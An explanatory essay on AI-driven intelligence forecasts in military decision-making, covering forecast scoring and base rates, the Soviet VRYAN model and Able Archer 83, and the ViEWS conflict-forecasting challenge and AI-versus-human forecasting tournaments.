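# Predictive intelligence assessments from AI systems and the drift toward automated military decisions

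## How an intelligence forecast becomes a military decision

An intelligence assessment is an analyst's judgement, written for a decision-maker, about what is happening or will happen. It usually includes a stated likelihood. Many assessments describe the present, such as which units are near a border. A predictive assessment concerns the future or something hidden, such as an opponent's intent or whether a particular man belongs to an armed group.

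Armed forces increasingly get assessments of both sorts from decision support systems, software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations to a person who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train them on large volumes of data, so one platform may recognise tanks in drone video, sift intercepted calls and draft a briefing. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran a computer model that looked for signs of a nuclear attack, and by 2026 the United States was using AI-enabled software in its strikes on Iran.

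In most cases, a human commander still has formal authority over the use of force, but the commander's decision can add a lot or a little to what the software has already produced. Drift toward automated decisions is a gradual change in which people keep that authority while machine outputs increasingly determine what happens.

### From assessment to order

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets rules for their assessments in a directive called *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive ties words to percentages in seven bands, including "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). It treats likelihood separately from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst may think an attack is unlikely but have little confidence in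 that view because the sources are thin. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In practice, analysts seem to follow the directive less strictly. A writer and editor of thousands of assessments reported in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of them used the official framework.

Staff in a military headquarters use the assessment in planning. The US Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), a manual for intelligence staffs, sets out seven planning steps. The staff receive a mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, war-game them and compare them. The commander then approves one, and the staff write the orders. A course of action is one complete option for a force, covering who does what, where, when and with which means.

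Staff make the forecast early, during mission analysis. They work out what the enemy wants and what means it has, then list every feasible, distinct course of action open to it. They rank these from most to least likely and mark the one most dangerous to their own side. The manual illustrates this with a scene from an old British tactical tale, in which a Boer intelligence officer tells his commander how an inexperienced British lieutenant might defend a river crossing. The officer ranks occupying the riverbed last, an option British doctrine condemns, but keeps it on the list because it would do the Boers the most harm. He then asks for scouts to find out which option the lieutenant has taken, and the answer comes before anyone attacks.

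The US Army concedes in the same chapter that nobody can predict which course the enemy will choose. It still has the commander approve a plan optimised against the most likely one, with contingency options for the rest. If four enemy options have chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the most likely one will probably not happen, and a commander who sees only their ranking cannot know this.

The forecast then shapes the rest of the plan. Staff play their own options against the enemy's in a war game of action, reaction and counteraction. For each enemy course of action, they list high-value targets, the assets the enemy would need to carry it out. They also list the places and signs to watch. During the operation, they compare events with this list and alert the commander when something calls for a decision. So even without AI, a guess about the enemy's plan helps determine what the force will strike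 and which events staff will bring to the commander.

### What the machine produces and what people still do

Militaries can use an AI system at several points in this process, and the system can produce four kinds of output. The examples below concern an imaginary river crossing.

| Output | Example | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Twelve bridging vehicles stand in the wood east of the river | At once, with a patrol or another sensor |
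| Prediction | The enemy brigade will probably cross within 48 hours | After 48 hours |
| Recommendation | Move the reserve battalion to the northern bridge | Only in part, since nobody sees what the other options would have brought |
| Execution | The software sends a fire mission to the guns | Afterwards, by its effects |

This division resembles an older one from engineering psychology. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that machines can take over into four classes, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and warned that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military command, treats the distinction between description and recommendation as the most important one. It contrasts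 the American TITAN ground stations, which gather and display battlefield data, with Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that brings AI agents into planning. A better display improves a commander's awareness, while a planning agent changes the options the commander chooses from. This is also why Wood and colleagues want debates to name the exact type of system, since a criticism of one type may not apply to another.

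Military planners have reasons to want more than a description of the situation. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out that a staff has to plan for a larger area because forces move faster and weapons reach further than before. They match AI techniques to each stage of planning, but acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature the existing systems are.

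People can have three roles in acting on these outputs. They can approve each action before it happens, watch an automatic process with the power to veto it, or set limits in advance, such as an area, a time window and a class of target, and let the system run inside them. In the usual terms, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines, a human "in the loop" is directly involved, one "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and one "off the loop" is absent. A commander who sets limits in advance fits none of these terms well, because the commander is absent from each engagement but responsible for the limits on all of them.

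Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which part of the process is being considered. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Forecasts raise the same difficulty before the decision to strike, because the commander who approves it may have had no part in the prediction that flagged the target.

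*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Brazilian design for a system that splits an officer's request into tasks for specialised agents. A human must approve each recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the system must supply a justification that the officer can trace to the data. However, the assessments on which the agents base these recommendations apparently would not need separate approval.

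### How a forecast drifts toward action

In this invented example, a brigade holds one bank of a river under rocket fire. In January its headquarters receives software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. In tests the software correctly recognised launchers 95 times out of 100. In March an update adds the probability that each launcher will fire within the hour, and the analysts start sorting the launchers by that probability because there are too many to look at. In May the gunners ask for a column naming the battery best placed to hit each launcher, and an officer approves every strike.

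Approval takes eight minutes, but the launchers drive off after six. So in July the commander orders that any launcher with a figure above 80% be sent straight to a battery as a target unless the duty officer cancels within a minute. By September the duty officer is covering three sectors and cancels almost nothing. The commander knows this and adds a rule limiting the automatic missions to certain map squares.

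Nobody at any meeting proposed automating the decision to fire. Each change addressed a real complaint, but within six months the system went from describing targets to executing strikes, while humans went from approving strikes to vetoing them to setting limits in advance. The worst part is the 80% threshold. The figure was first used to sort a screen and later to authorize fire, but nobody checked whether launchers marked 80% actually fired 80% of the time. The January test didn't answer that question because it measured how well the system recognized launchers.

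The veto in July would work only if the duty officer were willing and able to disagree with the software. Automation bias makes that less likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the United States Military Academy and of the general public, uses a definition from medical informatics, the tendency "to over-rely on automation". People may accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when the duty officer lets a doubtful mission through, or miss what the machine did not flag, as when the analysts never scroll to the bottom of the sorted list. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of machine advice that people would do well to take. Experiments can measure how strong either tendency is among people who review military recommendations.

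### How often an alarm is right

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence that watches for signs of a coming attack and alerts decision-makers. Suppose that attacks occur in 1% of weeks. This figure is the base rate, the frequency of the predicted event over the period examined. Suppose also that a warning system raises an alarm in 90% of weeks with an attack and in 5% of weeks without one. Alarms in weeks without an attack are false alarms.

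Over 10,000 weeks there will be 100 with an attack, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 quiet weeks. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of attacks caught and *f* for the share of quiet weeks with a false alarm, the general formula is:

chance of attack after an alarm = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

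Here it gives 0.009 / 0.0585, or 0.154, so 85% of the system's alarms are false, even though it raises false alarms in only 5% of quiet weeks. A buyer who hears only the 5% figure will badly misjudge the product.

Even if the system caught every attack, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms to 1% of quiet weeks would help more, making 48% of alarms correct. If attacks were ten times rarer, fewer than 2% of the original system's alarms would be correct. Tests can therefore mislead when attacks are more common in them than in reality. On a test set with equal numbers of attack weeks and quiet weeks, 95% of the original system's alarms would be correct.

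An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. This one raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 15%, while silence lowers it to about 0.1%. But the ODNI scale labels 15% "very unlikely", so an analyst who followed the directive would have to tell the commander that an attack that week was very unlikely, even though the alarm was sounding.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much expense and disruption the response would cause. The system produces about three alarms a year, and a correct one about every two years. A commander can order an extra reconnaissance flight every time. In general, a response is worthwhile when the chance of attack multiplied by the loss the response would avert exceeds the burden of responding. At a 15% chance, the averted loss has to be more than about 6.7 times that burden. Calling up reservists three times a year might fail that test,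 and after a few call-ups with no attack, people may stop believing the alarm.

A provocative response is worse, because it can cause the attack it was meant to counter. Suppose that mobilisation stops half of the attacks that are coming, but in a week when no attack is coming, it has some chance of frightening the opponent into one. There are five and a half false alarms for each correct one, so mobilising at every alarm causes more attacks than it prevents once that chance passes 9%. The opponent may also run a warning system, which would flag the mobilisation as preparation for war. The 1% base rate used in this calculation would then no longer hold.

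### Scoring a forecaster

The 15% is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. An attack should occur in about 15 of every 100 weeks to which the forecaster gave 15%. Good calibration alone proves little, because a forecaster who says 1% every week is perfectly calibrated in this example but never gives warning of an attack.

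The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also improves when a forecaster tells dangerous weeks from quiet ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

A forecaster who ignores the warning system and gives the 1% base rate every week scores 0.0099, where lower is better. One who says 15% after an alarm and 0.1% after silence scores 0.0086, which is 13% better. A commander who treats every alarm as a certain attack and every silence as certain peace scores 0.0505, about five times worse than the base-rate forecaster. The last two use the same warning software, so the damage comes from turning its probability into a yes or no. Scores for rare events always look small, so they are meaningful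 only when compared with the base-rate forecaster's score.

### Whether reliability is the right test

In *From Reliability to Fit* (August 2026), C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, doubts that commanders can use reliability scores to decide when to trust a machine's forecast. He accepts such scores for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because an operator can in principle verify the identification and developers can retrain a model that gets it wrong. He thinks they are least helpful for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent. Nobody can know in advance whether these are right, and the answer may stay in dispute afterwards, since the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

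Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. He considers an enemy commander's intentions a mystery. He also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that a system that usually works can be more dangerous than one that often fails, because its operators stop paying attention. A high reliability score might therefore make automation bias worse.

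Pfaff proposes replacing reliability with "fit", a property of the people and the software together. He compares it to the fitness of a predator, which does not need to catch all the prey it chases. Commanders would ask whether the combined system picks up and presents the relevant information, whether it produces plausible explanations that can guide action, and whether it revises them in response to feedback. They would repeat these questions in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the system's picture of the battlefield was becoming less accurate.

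Nobody can verify a forecast in advance, but forecasts can be scored afterwards, as meteorologists have done for decades. A single forecast that a brigade will probably cross a river by Friday says little about the forecaster's accuracy, whether or not the brigade crosses. Two hundred such forecasts can show whether events described as probable happen 70% of the time or 40%. ODNI asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly, partly so that their accuracy can be checked later. Researchers already run such checks on public forecasts of armed conflict.

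I would not want to press the objection too far on warnings of attack, where the numbers are small.

If 1% of weeks contain an attack, a decade will include about five attacks. A system with a true catch rate of 55% would catch all five about one time in twenty, so even a perfect record over a decade would be weak evidence for the 90% catch rate in the example. Military responses also make the record harder to interpret. If a force mobilises after an alarm and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy, and analysts cannot tell from the score which happened.

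The objection holds for frequent, observable events, such as whether a launcher fires within the hour. It holds for intent only where the intent can be observed through such an event. For recommended courses of action, Pfaff's doubt mostly stands, because a force carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. But his alternative also needs scores. His essay gives no threshold for adequate fit, and to find out whether a system was fitting events less well over time, a staff would have to record each forecast, its stated probability and the outcome, then compare earlier forecasts with what happened. The ODNI directive requires regular reviews of analytic products but sets no scoring rule, and analysts who avoid the percentage scale leave little to score.

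## VRYAN: the Soviet computer model that looked for signs of a nuclear attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began running VRYAN, a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. The name came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts believed that the United States might launch such an attack if it ever became strong enough, and they wanted the model to warn them before that happened. Nobody had ever attacked a nuclear-armed country in this way, so the KGB had no past cases to check the model against.

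The main public source on VRYAN is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Board members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but they never saw the individual data in the model, and they qualify many details with "reportedly". The US government released most of the report in October 2015, after what the National Security Archive (2015), a group that publishes declassified records, called a 12-year fight. Censors blacked out many of the report's sources.

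The board uses the name VRYAN for both the computer model and a worldwide collection effort that began in 1981. Historians usually call the collection effort RYAN. The two need separate names because much of the evidence about the collectors is of little use for understanding the computer.

### One number for the balance of power

The KGB started developing the model in the mid-1970s. The agency told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one, and the Politburo approved. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 elements and gave each a weight. They reportedly picked the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force,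 natural resources and currency reserves.

The program boiled all this down to one number. It set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

| Score | Meaning, according to the board |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

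The board does not give the formula. In the simplest model of this kind, each side's power is a weighted sum, with *w* for the weight of an element and *s* and *u* for its Soviet and American values:

score = 100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w* × *u*)

If the United States grows faster than the Soviet Union, a score like this can fall even though the Soviet Union is growing and no American missile has moved. If Soviet power stood still, a 12.5% rise in American power would lower the score from 45 to 40. If American power grew 3% a year faster than Soviet power, the same fall would take about four years.

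So the score measured whether an attack might become tempting. It gave no probability of an attack, and there was no base rate to calculate one from. The KGB's analysts assumed that Soviet weakness would lead to an American attack. The thresholds were also a matter of opinion, since there were no past attacks to show whether the danger changed at a score of 40.

Some KGB officers had hoped that technological progress would raise the score over time, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The board gives no other dated result, so its account doesn't show when or how fast the score fell. The low figure may have been a reasonable description of Soviet weakness, even though the KGB drew the wrong conclusion from it about American intentions. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads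 their plans required.

KGB specialists chose which facts VRYAN counted and set their weights by hand, and the software did the arithmetic. A machine-learning system would instead have fitted its weights to past examples, but there were no American first strikes to learn from. Its developers would have had to train it on something else, perhaps older wars, and would then have made much the same assumption as the KGB's specialists. One advantage of hand-set weights is that a sceptic with access could have looked up any of them and disputed it.

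### Operation RYAN and the reports from London

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. (The board dates the conference to May in one passage and March in another.) He made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top collection priority. A new KGB institute had until November to prepare instructions for officers abroad. It asked for more time and did not get it, and some field officers blamed the rush for badly conceived requirements.

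In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its offices in NATO countries, known as residencies, a standing order to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Residencies had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Some signs they had to look for were plausible, such as changes at the airfields used by the president's airborne headquarters, but others were odd. Officers in the United States had to follow the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, and those in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

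None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the residency was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands, but the reports continued. In March 1984 the chief ordered one on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. His staff had found the story in a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for more than three years. That month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. The residency also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on Moscow's list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

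The board describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' fears led to more reports, which made them more afraid. KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell when an item came from a newspaper.

A report from London should have raised the estimated chance of an attack only if such a report was more likely before an attack than in a quiet week. British hospitals need blood in peacetime too, and if London would have sent its blood-donor reports either way, no number of them should have changed the estimate. The estimate could still have risen wrongly even if nobody lied. In an invented example, a reader in Moscow wrongly treats each report as twice as likely before an attack and as independent of the rest. Each report then doubles the odds of an attack, and ten multiply them by 1,024, turning odds of 1 to 10,000 into roughly 1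 to 10. A single residency sending one report a fortnight would send ten in less than five months.

The fortnightly reports could have slowed the cycle by giving Moscow a record of the weeks without signs of war, since they were due even when nothing had happened. But London often failed to send them, and Moscow had to issue reminders.

It is less clear whether any of this changed VRYAN's score. The board writes that even innocuous items found their way into "the data base", but it does not trace a change in the score to a field report. There is good evidence of a feedback loop between headquarters and its officers, but the computer's part in it is an inference. Switching to machine learning would not remove the loop, because a model trained on reports from officers who know which signs their superiors want would learn what the superiors had asked for.

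### What the score influenced

The board reports that the Politburo received VRYAN's results once a month. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military operational plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. It wrote that it was "not clear" how far the score shaped the Politburo's thinking.

According to a more alarming passage, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the surrounding words, so readers cannot tell who made this claim or how much the board trusted it. The passage is weak evidence for the Business Insider headline *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war*.

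The board suspected that a seemingly scientific model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. According to a 1988 US national intelligence estimate, which the board quotes, it was "possible" that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

The timing is evidence against the model having had a strong influence. By 1984 the score was five points above the critical level, yet the KGB's alarm faded that year. By mid-1984 officers in London and Moscow felt that instructions on RYAN were becoming a ritual. In January 1985 the acting chief in London raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with an expletive. The board attributes the change to events outside the model. The expected attack had not come, and some of the leaders most suspicious of the United States had died or lost their posts.

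The board does not mention anyone at the KGB being held responsible for the false forecast. Andropov, who had ordered the collection effort, became leader of the Soviet Union in November 1982. In 1989 RYAN still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities.

### How close Able Archer came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they also tested new communication procedures and simulated moving their forces through every stage of alert. In an unusual response, according to the board, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence flights, suspended almost all other flying from 4 to 10 November, and carried nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB residencies in Western Europe to check for signs of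 an impending attack.

The board had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their worry "difficult to gauge". It concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The National Security Archive considers the board's findings the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that there was no near-war and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983. Much of his case concerns Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British and was the first to claim that the Able Archer exercise had caused near-panic in Moscow. Miles finds that most of the evidence for a near-war consists of four published versions of Gordievsky's recollections. The KGB documents that Gordievsky smuggled out confirm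 that RYAN existed, but none directly connects it with the exercise.

Miles also draws on archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries. In July 1981, a few months after the KGB conference, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Senior Soviet officials barely mention Able Archer in their memoirs. The head of KGB foreign intelligence thought the most dangerous episode of the decade was the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983. Miles notes that the historians who have used Eastern sources most tend to be the most sceptical that war was close. But the KGB's archives have never been generally open, so a missing document proves less than it would elsewhere.

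His claim about RYAN need not contradict the board's date of 1979 for the computer model, because the KGB could have had a working model while it was still building its system for collecting warning signs.

The evidence for the Soviet air alert also depends little on Gordievsky's reliability, since American intelligence detected part of the alert independently. It is harder to determine what the alert meant. American analysts argued in 1984 that Moscow would have readied far more than selected air units if it had really expected an attack. The board replied that a frightened government might take limited, secret precautions to avoid provoking the attack it feared. Both accounts fit what the Americans saw. The flying ban overlapped with a Soviet national holiday, which is one reason it did not seem strange at first. There is therefore fairly good evidence of a serious military precaution,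 but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike.

The board was harsher on the American forecasters than on the Soviet ones. In two 1984 estimates, the Americans stated flatly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, although they admitted knowing little about how those leaders made decisions. Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Many Americans assumed that nobody could seriously believe the KGB's starting premise that a stronger America might attack.

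The board wanted analysts to give each major explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought the war talk was probably propaganda, but if the fear was real and the United States ignored it, a provocative exercise might have set off the Soviet warning system. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had gone on alert and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness in response. The board judged this the right decision but noted that he had made it on instinct, because nobody had told him the Soviets might be afraid.

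## ViEWS: public forecasts of armed conflict and their accuracy

ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, predicts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run it and publish its forecasts, so anyone can compare them with the death counts that follow, which no outsider could do with the KGB's model.

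*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that UN bodies and governments increasingly want such forecasts, and that some include them in their officials' dashboards. Hegre and colleagues think forecasts might prompt someone to stop a conflict from escalating, but more realistically would help agencies deal with the consequences. If forecasts are used that way, a false alarm might send relief supplies to the wrong border, which is much less dangerous than mobilising an army.

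### Countries, map cells and months

ViEWS forecasts armed conflict for whole countries around the world. For Africa and the Middle East, it also makes forecasts for square cells half a degree of latitude and longitude across, or about 55 km near the equator. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a rival model, counts 13,110 of these cells.

The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deaths from organised violence. When the ViEWS team invited other researchers to a competition, it gave them about 100 further variables at each level. Such variables describe, for example, past fighting, political institutions and the economy.

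ViEWS combines several models into an ensemble. Suppose three models predict 0, 10 and 50 deaths in a country next month. A plain average gives 20, while weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give 13. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because some errors cancel. It helps much less if all three learned mainly from past fighting, because they will then miss the same new wars.

ViEWS forecasts conflict up to 36 months ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls its ensemble the leading benchmark in the field and compares it with a model called ShapeFinder, which finds earlier sequences of deaths with a similar shape and averages what happened next. The comparison covers four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. The paper uses six months on the grounds that three may be too short for a warning system and twelve probably exceeds the limits of reliable prediction. If that is right,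 recent changes in the fighting are little help in predicting most of the 36 months.

### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

The ViEWS team had already run one competition, in which entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse than a baseline that always predicted no change. Hegre and colleagues still considered complex models with large amounts of data the best individual forecasting tools, but even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places.

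For the next challenge, the team asked for probabilities instead of a single number. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, or a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and an aid agency would want to know which.

Thirteen teams entered 23 models, according to PRIO (2024). They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. For every country or cell, a team could submit between 15 and 1,000 simulated death counts. If 30 out of 1,000 counts were above 100, the team was forecasting a 3% chance of more than 100 deaths. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which presents one of the entries, stresses that the teams were forecasting outcomes nobody yet knew.

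The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October, as the rules required. These forecasts are weaker evidence because the researchers who designed the models knew which wars had broken out.

The organisers ranked entries mainly by the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which they describe as a generalisation of the Brier score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

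*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that *x* or fewer people will die. *H*(*x*) is 0 when *x* is below the actual number of deaths and 1 otherwise. A perfect score is 0. If a forecaster gives a single number, the score is the difference between that number and the actual number of deaths, so predicting 20 deaths when 50 people die scores 30.

Forecasters gain little under CRPS by warning of an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none. A forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0 if nobody dies and 120 if 120 people die, which averages 1.2. A forecaster who states the risk exactly scores 0.012 and about 117.6 in the same two cases, which averages 1.188. Knowing the true risk therefore improves the average score by only 1%. In general, if the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the forecaster who states it exactly averages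 (1 − *p*) times the score of the one who always predicts zero.

A second measure, the ignorance score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Halving that probability adds one point to the score, and a probability of zero gives an infinite penalty. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes another entry, notes that the challenge used an adjusted version that groups death counts into bins. The third measure, the mean interval score, favours narrow ranges but penalises a forecaster when the outcome falls outside the range.

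The organisers supplied simple baselines for comparison, some of which they added after the challenge had begun. One of these later baselines, which they call "conflictology", treats a country's last 12 monthly death counts as the possible outcomes for a future month. Two entrants from Karlsruhe, Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, had already built a model on the same idea.

The table gives average interval scores at country level for the six test years, with a neural network from the University of Turin as an example of a more complex entry.

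| Forecast | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Last observed month repeated | 3,120 |
| No deaths anywhere | 1,363 |
| Random months from any country over 20 years | 1,101 |
| The same country's last 12 months | 874 |
| University of Turin's neural network | 861 |

The neural network beat the 12-month baseline by 1.4% on average, but did better in only two of the six years. It also did better on CRPS, while the baseline did better on the ignorance score. Assuming that next month will resemble recent months is therefore hard to beat. The baseline that repeats the last observed month did much worse on average, mostly because its forecasts for 2023 carried forward deaths from October 2022 that did not recur. Ethiopia is probably the main reason, since a ceasefire there in November 2022 ended a very bloody war.

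### Why new wars are harder to predict

Most deaths occur in wars already under way. From August 2024 to July 2025, *Dynamic Attention* counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, 14,537 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 10,506 in Sudan. All four had major conflicts before the period began, so a forecaster who assumed that the fighting would continue would have predicted high death tolls in the right places.

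A model forecasting a new war has no death counts from that war to learn from. There may be signs of tension, but many countries show them and stay at peace. If 50 countries look equally tense and one of them goes to war each year, a model that correctly identifies all 50 can give each only a 2% chance of war, so peace is still its most likely outcome for every one of them. Any warning system has this base-rate problem, which explains why Hegre and colleagues consider single-number forecasts least informative where early warning would be most useful.

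Some entrants tried to detect warning signs before anyone died. ConflictForecast's model combined records of past violence with 15 topics that an algorithm found in more than 6 million newspaper articles. Another Karlsruhe team estimated each country's future deaths from its past deaths. This model is easy to understand, but it cannot predict the outbreak of a conflict.

Claims of high accuracy can hide this weakness. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which forecast rebellions, insurgencies and other crises. Its developers claimed an accuracy of more than 80%. But suppose that 15 out of 100 countries have a rebellion, and that the next month one rebellion ends and another begins elsewhere. Someone who predicts no change is right about 98 countries but misses the only new rebellion. The ICEWS models may have had skill,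 but their developers would have to show that the models beat a no-change forecast, especially in countries at peace. In the ViEWS data, predicting no deaths is right for 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months.

Accuracy figures can also be misleading when a conflict escalates, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows. Ukraine already had a low-level war in the Donbas, so a yes-or-no forecast that conflict would continue in the country was correct, even though it did not predict the largest war in Europe since 1945. Forecasting the number of deaths makes this error visible. ViEWS's map-cell forecasts covered only Africa and the Middle East, so they did not include Ukraine.

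In the challenge, forecasts for 2022 used data up to October 2021. The 12-month baseline had only the small death counts from the Donbas, so it could not have assigned any probability to a war on the scale that followed. A more complex model would have needed some evidence of Russia's intentions. Even troop movements were ambiguous, because Russia had massed forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. Once the invasion had begun, a model that used recent deaths could adjust within a few months, which was useful for planning aid but too late to warn of the invasion.

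### Language models against skilled forecasters

ViEWS and its rivals predict one kind of number, but a language model can search for news relevant to almost any question about the future and give a probability. Developers usually add software that splits the question into parts, runs the searches and combines the answers of several models.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested such systems against experienced human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed in its tournament of 297 questions. Metaculus gave 99 of those questions to ten Pros, whose answers the bots could not see, and compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, updated the comparison.

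| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros (0 = equal, negative = Pros ahead) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead over the bots in the two 2026 tournaments was too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better. Still, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

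ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, including ones from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from databases, including one of armed conflicts. The institute acknowledges that language models may have an advantage on the database questions because they can look up a lot of data and work out base rates.

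ForecastBench takes its other type of question from prediction markets and similar platforms, and Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on those questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on subjects such as data-centre restrictions, a hantavirus outbreak and the oil price. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, and estimates that it took him less than 150 hours.

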